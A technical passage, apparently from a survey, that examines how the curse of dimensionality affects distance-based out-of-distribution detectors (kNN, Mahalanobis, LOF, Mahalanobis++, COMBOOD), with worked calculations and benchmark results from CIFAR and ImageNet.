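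A related argument concerns the size of the region that holds an input's neighbours. In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) imagine 50,000 points spread uniformly over a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds ten of them must have a volume of 10/50,000, or 0.0002. Its sides then have length

0.0002^(1/2048) ≈ 0.9958

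which is nearly the whole range of every feature. In two dimensions the sides would be 0.014. The ten neighbours still occupy only a five-thousandth of the volume, but in any single feature they can differ from the input by almost as much as a random point can.

This is bad for density estimates, which assume that the neighbourhood is small. Given the kNN distance rₖ(z), the usual estimate of the density of the training data at z is

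p̂(z) = (k − 1) / (N · V)

where V is the volume of a ball with radius rₖ(z). What this estimates is the average density inside the ball. If the ball is large, it can cover dense and sparse regions alike, and the average reveals little about z.

Ghosal and colleagues turn this into a bound on detection. They call an input ID if the true density p(z) is at least some value λ, and OOD if it is lower. Let Δ(m) be the difference between the average true density of the two groups, and Δ̂(m) the same difference computed from the estimates. Their Theorem 4.1 is

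Δ̂(m) ≥ Δ(m) − O((k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2))

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". The second part of the error comes from using only k neighbours and does not depend on m. The first part comes from the size of the neighbourhood, and it is the side of a cube that holds a share k/N of uniform data. The middle column below uses k/N = 0.001, the value in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector.

| Dimension m | (k/N)^(1/m) for k/N = 0.001 | N that would lower it to 0.1, with k = 50 |
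|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 0.93 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| 2,048 | 0.997 | 5 × 10²⁰⁴⁹ |

No dataset could be as large as the lower rows require, and a better estimator would not help in the worst case. The error term comes from *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020), which also shows that the error shrinks as N^(−1/(m+2)) with the best choice of k, and that no method can improve on this rate for every density of the kind it considers. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data at m = 2 and 4,096 times as much at m = 10.

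But Theorem 4.1 is a lower bound. Once the error term exceeds Δ(m), the bound is negative, so the estimated gap could still be large. Ghosal and colleagues infer that the gap is likely to approach zero, which does not follow. The hidden constant can also change with m. Data spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 have a density of 0.32 at m = 2 and about 4 × 10³⁹ at m = 100, so the figure 0.93 alone is not enough to tell whether the error is large or negligible. The proof also divides the error by the probability of the rarer group, which multiplies it by 20 if 5% of the training distribution lies below λ.

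A detector only needs to score unfamiliar inputs higher than familiar ones, so a density estimate that is wrong by the same factor everywhere ranks inputs as well as an accurate one. In high dimensions, small differences in distance also correspond to large differences in estimated density. At m = 1,000, a kNN distance that is 1% longer implies a density about 21,000 times lower.

The theorem's "OOD" inputs are also unusual. The proof averages both groups over the training distribution, so its OOD group consists of rare ID inputs. In the traffic-sign example, these would be uncommon European signs, and a Chinese sign that never occurs in the training distribution would not be counted. The proof also depends on a result by Zhao and Lai, which requires the data to fill a bounded region where the density changes gradually and stays above some positive value. For data with tails, such as a normal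 distribution, they show that the total error of the plain kNN estimate is infinite.

Image features probably break these conditions in a way that helps the detector. If 2,048 features vary together, the data lie near a surface, and their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which they mostly vary, is well below m. With ten such directions, the 0.50 in the table would be a better guide than the 0.997.

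The experiments in the same paper fit this reading. Ghosal and colleagues use the bound to motivate training a network to rely on a subset of its features, but they also tested plain kNN distance on a CIFAR-10 encoder with 342 outputs. The first part of the error term is 0.98 at that dimension, yet the detector had an average AUROC of 96.4% on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, it had an AUROC of 87.9% and an FPR95 of 58%. That is a poor result for a safety system, but eight methods that use the network's outputs and no distances had FPR95 values between 51% and 65% on the same images. Since all of them found near-OOD detection hard, it is difficult to blame distance in particular.

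### Estimating the covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis distance has a separate problem because it needs the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate when there are 2,048 features. N training vectors span at most N − 1 directions after their mean is subtracted, and the estimated variance is zero in every other direction. If N is below the number of features m, Σ therefore has no inverse, and the distance is undefined because computing it would mean dividing by zero.

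The estimate remains distorted when N is well above m. The eigenvalues of Σ are the variances of the data along its principal directions. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, so that Σ is the identity matrix and every true eigenvalue is 1. Random-matrix theory puts the estimated eigenvalues of a large sample between

(1 − √(m/N))² and (1 + √(m/N))²

With four training vectors for each feature, m/N is 0.25 and the range is 0.25 to 2.25. In the squared distance, a deviation along the narrowest estimated direction counts four times as much as it should, and a deviation along the widest counts less than half as much as it should.

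The narrow directions are those in which the training vectors happen to lie close together, and new ID vectors cannot be expected to do the same. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect on simulated normal data with 2,000 features. With 5,000 training vectors, those vectors lie about 45 from the mean, while in theory new vectors from the same distribution lie at about 58. They conclude that the detector can recognise OOD inputs only beyond a distance of about 62, or about 50 with 20,000 training vectors. A threshold set on the training scores would reject almost every new ID input. Using held-out data, as in conformal prediction, corrects the threshold but does not restore the separation lost because of the distorted matrix.

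For normal data with uncorrelated features, estimating the covariance matrix from N training vectors with m features multiplies the gap between ID and OOD scores, measured in standard deviations, by about √(1 − m/N). With 2,000 features, this factor is 0.77 for 5,000 vectors and 0.98 for 50,000. It is close to zero when N is barely larger than m. This explains why the Mahalanobis detector did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 50%, in the paper's simulation with 2,000 features and two clusters of 1,000 training points each. LOF stayed above 80%. The two clusters shared one covariance matrix, so N equalled m, and after the two cluster means were subtracted, the matrix could not have had an inverse. With 10,000 points per cluster, the Mahalanobis detector came close to LOF.

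Random variation in the features, as well as estimation error, can make OOD inputs hard to detect. In another simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues shifted the OOD data by 8 standard deviations in total, either spread over the 2,000 features or placed in one of them. They report that the Mahalanobis distance fails to separate these inputs from ID ones at N = 5,000 and does better at N = 50,000. But the shift adds only 64 to the squared distance, which has a standard deviation of 63 among ID inputs, so the two groups would be only about one standard deviation apart even with the exact covariance matrix. More data can remove the estimation error but not this random variation, which is the larger obstacle here. For a shift of 32 standard deviations, which adds 1,024 to the squared distance, the estimation error hardly matters.

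Shrinkage is the standard remedy. It mixes the estimated matrix S with a simple one:

Σ* = (1 − α)S + αvI

where I is the identity matrix, v is the average variance of the features and α lies between 0 and 1. Every eigenvalue moves towards v, so for any α above zero the matrix has an inverse, even when N is below m. With α = 0.5, the range from 0.25 to 2.25 narrows to between 0.625 and 1.625. People can choose α by validation, or compute it from the data with a formula that Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published in 2004, which avoids adding a setting.

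But shrinkage also widens directions that really are narrow. In the radar and camera example, the true eigenvalues were 1.9 and 0.1, and the squared distances were 80 for the close object that looked short and 4.2 for the one that looked tall. With α = 0.5, the eigenvalues become 1.45 and 0.55, and the squared distances become 14.5 and 5.5. The detector can still tell the objects apart, but much less clearly, because shrinkage has halved the correlation that made the strange object stand out. If training examples were plentiful, a data-driven formula would choose a small α here.

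Maciejewski and colleagues tested two other simplifications on real images. One pools all classes to estimate a single covariance matrix, as Lee and colleagues did, and the other keeps only the variance of each feature. They compared both with a full covariance matrix for each class, with Euclidean distance to the class mean, and with LOF. One network, trained on CIFAR-10, produced 2,048 features, and another, trained on CIFAR-100, produced 1,664.

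| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against house numbers | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for each class | 89.3 | 85.9 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| One shared matrix | 91.1 | 78.2 | 81.8 | 65.7 |
| Variances only | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 69.8 |
| Euclidean distance | 93.0 | 87.4 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| LOF | 93.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 73.4 |

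No method is best throughout, and with a single network per dataset the small differences may be chance. The shared matrix does worst in both near-OOD tests. It should have less estimation error than the separate per-class matrices, because it is estimated from 50,000 images, while each separate matrix is estimated from 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. The separate CIFAR-100 matrices have no true inverse, because 500 images are too few for 1,664 features, yet they score almost four points higher than the shared matrix on CIFAR-10 images. The assumption that every class has the same shape may hurt detection more than a shortage of data does. Euclidean distance and LOF, which estimate no covariance matrix, do best in both near-OOD tests, in spaces where the first part would be above 0.99 according to the table of error terms.

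## The view that irrelevant features, not dimension, cause the failure

Suppose a car logs 100 readings, from brake temperature to tyre pressure. When the brakes overheat, one reading leaves its normal range and the other 99 stay normal. A distance measure adds up the differences in all 100 readings, so chance fluctuations in the 99 can hide the abnormal one. Some researchers think detectors fail on data with many features more because of this masking than because of distance concentration.

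Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (2012), object that people use "curse of dimensionality" for several different problems, including distance concentration, irrelevant features that conceal relevant information, and slow computation. In their conference tutorial *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2012), they conclude that concentration in itself is not the main problem. If an outlier deviates from the usual data in every feature, each extra feature makes it easier to recognise.

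### Simulations with a planted outlier

For the tutorial, they drew 100,000 points with between 1 and 1,000 independent features. The features were uniform between 0 and 1 in one version and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in another. They then added one outlier by hand, setting every feature to 0.9 in the uniform data or to two standard deviations from the mean in the normal data, and computed LOF scores with 50 neighbours.

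With a single feature, neither outlier is unusual. A fifth of the uniform points are at least as far from the middle as 0.9 is, and about 4,550 of the 100,000 normal points are at least two standard deviations from the mean. As the number of features grew, the distances between ordinary points concentrated, but the outliers stood out more, because a hundred moderately high values would almost never occur in the same input by chance.

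In a second set of simulations, the number of features stayed at 100, but only some were relevant. The outlier had unusual values in the relevant features and ordinary random values in the others. Zimek and colleagues conclude that irrelevant features can mask an outlier even when the dimension stays the same.

### How many relevant features are enough

A short calculation shows how the two effects compete. Take m independent features, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1 on ID data. The squared distance of an ID input from the mean is a sum of m squared values, with an average of m and a standard deviation of √(2m). Now let an OOD input have r of its features shifted by an amount s. Its squared distance is higher by r s² on average, so it stands out by

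r s² / √(2m)

standard deviations. The average squared distance to the training vectors gives the same result, because it is simply the squared distance from the mean plus m.

| Number of features m | Every feature shifted by 2 | One feature shifted by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 28 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 283 | 0.18 |

When every feature shifts, the signal grows with m and the noise only with √m, so adding features makes the OOD input easier to detect. When only one feature shifts, the signal stays at 25 while the noise keeps growing. A detector that measured only brake temperature would easily detect the overheating, but the overheating is hard to detect among 100 readings and impossible among 10,000.

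Most cases lie in between. With a shift of 2, an input needs about 18 relevant features out of 100, or about 177 out of 10,000, to stand out by five standard deviations. The required share falls from 18% to less than 2%. Doubling the number of features increases the noise by a factor of √2, so it helps only if the total squared shift grows by more than 41%.

In the normal data, each relevant feature adds 3 to the planted outlier's squared distance instead of 4, because the outlier's value of exactly 2 replaces a random value whose square averages 1. Among 100,000 ordinary points with 100 features, the most extreme lies roughly five standard deviations above the average squared distance, so the outlier would need about 24 relevant features to pass it. LOF is a different score, so the crossover in the simulation may come at a different number.

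### Separated clusters

Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger (1998), in *Density-Based Indexing for Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Queries*, had already answered the theorem of Beyer and colleagues with a similar argument. They wanted to find nearest neighbours in a large database by reading only the query's cluster, which works only if the neighbours are in that cluster.

Suppose that each cluster is a round normal cloud with standard deviation σ in every feature, and that the centres of two clusters are a distance Δ apart. The squared distance between two points averages 2σ²m if they come from the same cluster and 2σ²m + Δ² if they come from different ones. The ratio of these averages is

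1 + Δ² / (2σ²m)

As m grows, both kinds of distance concentrate, each around its own average. If the ratio stays above 1 by a fixed margin, this concentration removes the overlap between them, and the probability that a point's nearest neighbour belongs to its own cluster tends to 1. To keep the ratio above that margin, Δ² has to grow in proportion to m, as it does when each new feature separates the clusters a little more.

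Bennett and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten clusters. When they let the distance between the centres grow with the dimension, reading one cluster was enough for all 250 queries at every dimension they tried, from 10 to 500. When they fixed the distance at 2σ, their program had to read a growing share of the data as the dimension rose from 10 to 70, and it still missed true neighbours for up to 8% of queries.

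In both experiments, any two centres differed in only two features, so at 500 dimensions the other 498 were irrelevant to telling those clusters apart. The search still succeeded there because the gaps in the two relevant features were large enough. A high share of irrelevant features therefore does not by itself cause failure. This agrees with the formula above, in which success depends on the total squared shift compared with the noise.

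*How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (Powell, 2022) also supports this view with simulations. It measured how clearly 24 standard indices pick out the correct number of clusters in data with 5 to 350 features. When the clusters were normally distributed and well separated, adding features left all but one of the indices as clear as before or clearer.

These results apply only partly to OOD detection. Bennett and colleagues assume that queries come from the same distribution as the stored data, and say they have not analysed other queries. If OOD inputs are modelled as an extra cluster with no stored members, their squared distance to every stored vector is larger by at least the smallest Δ². But nobody can be sure that a new feature will separate the training data from OOD inputs they haven't seen.

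### Good rankings and fragile thresholds

Even when a detector ranks inputs well, its scores can be nearly identical. Zimek and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold for such scores "may be virtually impossible".

With 10,000 independent normal features, the distance of an ID input from the mean averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Shifting every feature by a quarter of its standard deviation raises the typical distance to 103. This is only a 3% difference, yet using distance as the score gives an AUROC of about 99.9%.

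"Virtually impossible" is too strong for an OOD detector. The warning fits the original problem of outlier detection, where the dataset contains the outliers and nobody has a clean sample. An engineer who has held-out ID inputs can use their scores to set the threshold, for instance by the conformal method, no matter how close together the scores are. In this example, a threshold of about 101.2 accepts 95% of ID inputs.

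In high dimensions, a fixed threshold works only while the sensors stay almost exactly as they were. If a new sensor makes every deviation from the mean 1% larger, all distances grow by 1%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 41%. With two features, the same change would raise it only to 5.3%. The engineers therefore have to check the threshold again after any change, and set a new one whenever they add or remove features. For 100 features, the 95% threshold would be about 11.2.

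### Hubs

High dimension can also distort which training examples appear as neighbours. Let Nₖ(x) be the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Its average over a dataset is always k, and in low dimensions most points have a value near k. In high dimensions a few points, called hubs, often have very large values, while many others, called antihubs, have values at or near zero. Researchers measure this "hubness" by the skewness of Nₖ, which is zero for a symmetric distribution.

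Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, explain how concentration produces hubs. When all distances are nearly equal, a point slightly nearer to the centre of the data is also slightly nearer to almost every other point. It therefore becomes a neighbour of many points without closely resembling any of them.

This matters most for explanations, because an assessor who looks up the neighbours of flagged inputs may see the same few training images each time, whatever the inputs show. Zimek and colleagues point out that antihubs may lie far from most other points and so get a high kNN distance without being unusual, which can cause false alarms.

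Some hubs are harmless. Nielsen and colleagues studied how five language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) after 50,000 short pieces of text from each of three collections. In every model, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations for more than 10,000 of the pieces. These hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, and predicting them was sensible. On one collection, the top guess of one model, Pythia, was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it was not. But the researchers did find harmful hubs when they compared the models' internal vectors by ordinary distance, which is the sort of comparison a kNN detector makes.

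Hubness depends on the data as well as the dimension. In Powell's simulations, it was strongest in data from a single normal distribution, weaker in uniform data, and weakest in clustered data.

### Intrinsic dimension

The number of features overstates the problem when features repeat one another. If two identical sensors recorded each of the car's 100 readings, the relevance formula would give the same result for the 200 features as for 100, because both the signal and the noise in the squared distance would double. Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2023), in *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection*, therefore urge authors to distinguish the number of features from the intrinsic dimension. They still call high dimensionality an open question, and are troubled that many surveys describe distance-based methods without discussing it.

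Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published a widely used estimator of intrinsic dimension in 2004. If the data near x spread evenly in d directions, the number of points within a distance t of x grows as tᵈ. With small d, many of the k nearest neighbours are much closer than the k-th, and with large d almost all of them are nearly as far away as the k-th. The estimate is

d̂(x) = (k − 1) / Σ ln(rₖ(x) / rⱼ(x))

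where rⱼ(x) is the distance to the j-th neighbour and the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. Four neighbours at distances 5, 6, 8 and 10 give an estimate of 2.1. Four at 9.3, 9.6, 9.8 and 10 give 22. In practice, people use more neighbours and average over many points, and the estimates still tend to be too low when the true dimension is high.

Hamidreza Kamkari and colleagues used intrinsic dimension for OOD detection in 2024. They worked with generative models, which learn to produce new examples and can also estimate the probability density at a given input. A model trained on varied photographs often assigns a higher density to simple pictures, such as house numbers, than to the photographs themselves, although it never produces such pictures. They explain that this can happen because a region with high density may still contain very little probability if the model's distribution is thin in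 most directions there. Their detector estimates the local intrinsic dimension from the model itself and accepts an input only if both the density and the local dimension are high.

But a low intrinsic dimension does not mean the features are relevant. The brake temperature may vary independently of everything else and matter for only one kind of fault, and the estimator uses no information about faults.

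### Searching for the relevant features

The simplest remedy is to check each feature separately. With 10,000 independent normal features, raising an alarm when any value is more than about 4.6 standard deviations from its mean gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. This check catches about 69% of inputs with one feature shifted by 5 standard deviations, while a threshold on the squared distance with the same false-alarm rate catches 7%. When 177 features are shifted by 2 standard deviations, the squared distance catches more than 99% of inputs and the separate checks catch about 62%. The better method therefore depends on the kind of outlier, which nobody knows beforehand.

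Checking single features also misses unusual combinations. In the earlier radar and camera example, the object's closeness and height were unusual only in combination. A detector that looks for such combinations has to search subsets of the features, called subspaces. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs, about 75 million sets of five and about 10³⁰ subsets in all.

Clustering programs can shorten this search by building larger subspaces only from smaller ones that already contain clusters. Zimek and colleagues know of no useful outlier measure that allows the same shortcut. Picking the subspace with the largest kNN distance does not work either. Adding a feature never shortens a distance, so the full feature set always has the largest kNN distance.

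One method in their tutorial, subspace outlier detection (SOD), starts from a group of neighbours, finds the features on which they closely agree, and measures how far the new input departs from the group in those features. This helps explain an alarm by identifying the features behind it. But Zimek and colleagues describe a vicious circle, in which finding good neighbours requires the relevant features and finding those features requires good neighbours.

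Any input will also look strange if a detector checks enough features or sets of features. With 1,000 independent normal features, about 93% of ordinary inputs have at least one value more than three standard deviations from the mean. There are about 75 million sets of five features out of 100, so a test that wrongly flagged an ordinary input only once in a million times would still raise about 75 false alarms on average for that input.

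Zimek and colleagues recommend choosing a few candidate subspaces before looking at the test input. HiCS (Keller, Müller and Böhm, 2012) does this by finding groups of features that depend on one another, then combines the LOF scores from those groups. It could find the pair of closeness and height from ID data alone, because the two are strongly correlated. The relevant groups in its published experiments had only two to five features. Engineers can also choose groups based on the faults they expect, such as brake temperature with brake pressure, but this won't catch a fault that appears only in a combination they didn't include.

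## The view that learned features remove most of the problem

Engineers can choose relevant features by hand when each feature has a meaning, as brake temperature does, but a single pixel has none. If a camera turns slightly, a striped crossing may shift by the width of one stripe, so that black pixels become white and white pixels become black. The distance between the two images is very large, although they show the same street. Many neural-network researchers therefore use an encoder to turn the pixels into features and measure distances only between those features.

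Learned features still have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, which the encoder used by Sun and colleagues turns into 512 features. For ImageNet-1K, a set of 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, each photograph's 150,528 pixel values become 2,048 features. The hope is that most of these features are relevant, because training favors features that vary with the object in the picture and ignore changes such as a small turn of the camera.

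### Nearest neighbours in encoder features

The detector of Sun and colleagues starts by running every training image x through the encoder φ. It divides each resulting vector by its own length,

z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

and stores it. A new image goes through the same two steps, and its kNN distance to the stored vectors is the score. The threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so no step needs an OOD image, and only the training of the encoder uses class labels.

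The division by length matters more than it may seem to. Suppose that a stored vector is (6, 8), a new ID image gives (12, 16) and an OOD image gives (4, 3). The ID vector points in exactly the same direction as the stored one but lies 10 away from it, while the OOD vector is only 5.4 away. After scaling, the stored vector and the ID vector are both (0.6, 0.8), and the OOD vector is (0.8, 0.6), at a distance of 0.28. Between vectors of length one, distance depends only on the angle θ:

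‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

Sun and colleagues found that ID images tended to have longer vectors than OOD images, so unscaled distances between ID images could be large, as in this example. On ImageNet, leaving out the scaling raised FPR95 by 61 percentage points, to almost 100%.

Their original experiments compared an encoder trained by ordinary classification with one trained using the contrastive loss described earlier, which draws images of the same class together.

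| Average FPR95 (%), 2022 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability, ordinary encoder | 57.7 | 67.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ordinary encoder | 37.9 | 87.4 |
| kNN distance, ordinary encoder | 29.2 | 54.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance, contrastive encoder | 16.5 | 63.2 |
| kNN distance, contrastive encoder | 11.1 | 38.5 |

The kNN distance did best with each encoder. On CIFAR-10, switching to the contrastive encoder lowered its FPR95 by 18 points, while switching from Mahalanobis to kNN distance on the same features lowered FPR95 by at most 9. On ImageNet, the choice of distance mattered more, lowering FPR95 by 33 or 25 points depending on the encoder, compared with 16 for changing the encoder. These figures are averages, and error rates varied widely by type of image. With the ordinary ImageNet encoder, the kNN detector accepted 11% of texture photographs and 78% of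 photographs of places.

Some simple detectors also performed poorly on good features. On the contrastive CIFAR-10 features, kNN distance had an FPR95 of 11.1%, compared with 40.1% for LOF, 52.3% for the one-class SVM and 65.5% for the isolation forest. A safety engineer therefore needs to know which detector was tested before relying on a claim that "simple detectors work on learned features".

### From ten classes to a thousand

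For years, researchers tested detectors on different OOD sets, which made results hard to compare. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran about 40 methods on common test sets in *OpenOOD v1.5* and reported results separately for near-OOD and far-OOD images. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which has 980 classes from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images.

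Alternatives to distance scores use the network's outputs. A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The simplest output score is the largest probability, since a low value means that no class fits well. The energy score combines all the logits into one number. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a distance score, equal to the distance to the nearest class mean minus the distance to the overall mean, where the second distance uses the covariance of all the data.

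| AUROC (%), near-OOD / far-OOD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| Largest class probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
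| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |

Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements*, use the same distance results as the baseline for their tests of reduced features.

Of these five methods, kNN distance is the best at near-OOD detection with 10 classes and the second worst with 1,000. It stays first or close to first on far-OOD images throughout. ASH, an output-based method that sets most of the network's last activations to zero, beats all five on ImageNet-1K, with 78.2% on near-OOD and 95.7% on far-OOD images, but scores only 75.3% and 78.5% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting and that kNN distance has no clear advantage on large datasets.

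The step from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is the cleanest test of how the number of classes affects detection. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, and the network design and the four far-OOD sets are the same. The far-OOD AUROC of kNN distance still falls by 10.6 points, and that of the largest class probability, which does not use distances, falls by 13.0. Neither the dimension nor the data size can explain these drops. A more likely cause is that the network separates 100 classes less well than ten. Its accuracy on ID images drops from 95% to 77%, and ID images that fall between classes look much like OOD images. From 200 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network and the number of features also change, so the effect of the number of classes is harder to isolate.

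The gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet comes partly from how the two groups were defined. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not easily say which OOD sets were similar in meaning, so they grouped the sets by detection difficulty.

### Mahalanobis distance after scaling

The plain Mahalanobis distance does badly on three of the four ID sets in the table, but it is among the best methods with some other ImageNet encoders. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, attribute this inconsistency to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class's features followed a 1,024-dimensional normal distribution, their lengths would be nearly equal, for the same reason that distances concentrate. In SwinV2-B, one network they examined, the lengths varied widely within and between classes.

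Long vectors then got high scores and short ones got low scores, whether the images were ID or OOD. An all-black image, for example, barely activates the network, so its vector is short and its score is low, even though no training image looks like it. Müller and Hein tested SwinV2-B on 17 kinds of noise and plain synthetic images, and for ten of these kinds the detector accepted at least 10% of the images.

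The proposed remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length one before computing the class means and the shared covariance matrix. It scales each new vector the same way and adds no settings to tune. With SwinV2-B, FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the detector passed all 17 synthetic tests. The scaling also brought the classes closer to having the same spread, which is the assumption behind using a shared matrix.

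They then tested 44 publicly available ImageNet networks on the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD. Averaged over the networks, FPR95 was 34.9% for Mahalanobis++ and 42.5% for the unscaled version. It was 48.9% for kNN distance, about the same as for the largest logit, and 43.6% for the best method that used only the outputs. Mahalanobis++ beat kNN distance on every network, which reverses the order that Sun and colleagues found. Newer encoders may be part of the reason, since most of these networks did not exist when researchers first compared the two distances.

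The encoder still matters a great deal. Scaling raised FPR95 slightly for an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used network design, from 49.5% to 52.0%, but lowered it from 95.5% to 44.5% for a ResNet-50 trained with the contrastive loss. The best network with Mahalanobis++ had an average FPR95 of 17.7%, so it accepted about one OOD image in six. Some of these may not have been errors, because most of the OOD sets contain a few images of ID classes, as Müller and Hein point out. They report NINCO separately because its makers removed such images. ID labels can also be wrong, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) turns verified label errors in ImageNet's validation set into a new near-OOD test.

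### Combining two distances

Scaling a vector to length one discards its length, which may carry information. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of this information by adding a second detector. The first detector is the kNN distance on scaled features from the last hidden layer. The second records the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer. It transforms these values to make their distribution more symmetric, standardises them, and computes a Mahalanobis distance from their overall mean, after adding a constant C = 1 to the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

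The two parts then form one score, which is high for familiar inputs:

score = −√n · log(r) + log p(v)

Here r is the kNN distance, n is the number of features, and p(v) is the normal density of the minima and maxima v. The earlier kNN density estimate would multiply log(r) by n, because the volume of a ball grows with the n-th power of its radius. With 512 features, the factor in this formula is about 23 instead of 512, which keeps the kNN term from dominating the normal-density term. Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not learn this combination from data.

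On CIFAR-10, COMBOOD has an AUROC of 91.1% on near-OOD images and 94.6% on far-OOD images, slightly above the 90.6% and 93.0% of kNN distance. On CIFAR-100, it beats kNN distance by 3.5 points on far-OOD images (85.9%) but trails it by 1.4 points on near-OOD images (78.8%). On ImageNet, it is slightly ahead on both near-OOD images (81.4% against 80.8%) and far-OOD images (98.4% against 98.0%). These tests follow the first version of OpenOOD, whose near-OOD group includes two image sets that version 1.5 counts as far-OOD. They therefore do not show that COMBOOD has solved the near-OOD problem at 1,000 classes, where kNN distance reached only 71.1% under version 1.5.

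### Labels and retraining

A critic can object that such a detector only adds a small, simple part to a very complicated one. An encoder with millions of weights lacks both of the virtues that Hodge and colleagues see in unsupervised methods, and it usually needs class labels as well. Even COMBOOD, which Rajasekaran and colleagues call unsupervised, needs labels, because its Mahalanobis part uses only the training images that the classifier gets right.

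The usual reply is that the system already contains the encoder. If a car uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians, its safety case has to cover that network anyway, and the detector only reads features that the network computes. This reply is fair for a system built around a classifier, but it is weaker when engineers add an encoder just for the detector or when the monitored system has no classes.

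Even an existing encoder can make the detector unpredictable. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained the same network design 50 times to recognise vehicles in radar images, each time with different random starting weights. They trained on simulated images with heavy added noise, then ran the kNN detector on four of the networks. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ID images, the detector flagged between 48% and 92% of the same simulated images without the noise, depending only on the starting weights. All four networks still classified most of these images correctly. The detector flagged fewer real radar images, between 16% and 32%, although the networks classified them less accurately.

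An engineer who retrains the network therefore has to test the detector again, even if the data and the design stay the same. Changing the design can also affect the detector's performance. *CORE* (2026) compares convolutional networks with transformers, two families of image-recognition networks, and finds that performance differs most for methods that work on features. It attributes this to hubs for kNN distance and to poor covariance estimates for Mahalanobis distance, two of the difficulties that encoders were supposed to remove.

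Self-supervised encoders address the complaint about labels more directly because they learn from images alone, for instance by producing similar features for two different crops of the same picture. A kNN detector on such features needs no class labels. Zhang and colleagues compared DINOv2, a large self-supervised encoder from Meta, with a classifier of the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels. DINOv2 did better in every OOD test. But they computed the scores from the outputs of a linear classifier trained on labels, so the experiment shows that the features are good but doesn't test how well a label-free distance would work on them.

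### What the encoder discards

If an encoder gives two images the same features, no detector that relies on those features can tell them apart. Training a classifier does not require it to keep information that doesn't help distinguish its own classes. For example, a network that recognises European traffic signs by shape and colour can discard the writing on them, so a detector using its features may not flag a Chinese sign with a familiar shape.

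Results from COMBOOD suggest that this loss is real. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and house numbers as the OOD set, kNN distance on the last hidden layer has an AUROC of 84.2%. Mahalanobis distance on the minima and maxima from all layers reaches 98.8%, although it uses far fewer numbers. The network's activations evidently differ for house numbers in a way that the scaled final features show less clearly. On near-OOD images, kNN distance does better than the minima and maxima, at 80.2% against 70.8%, so the final features keep much of what separates similar kinds of object.

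One response is to give the detector features from more layers. *MM++* (2026) extends Mahalanobis++ by joining scaled features from selected intermediate layers to those of the last one. But more layers do not always help. Lee and colleagues' original combination of several layers does worse than the last layer alone in all eight OpenOOD comparisons (near-OOD and far-OOD on each of the four ID sets).

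Training can also make classes too compact. Sun and colleagues attribute part of their success to compact classes, but *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each vector towards its class centre, makes OOD detection worse. OOD inputs are harder to detect if they also end up near a class centre.

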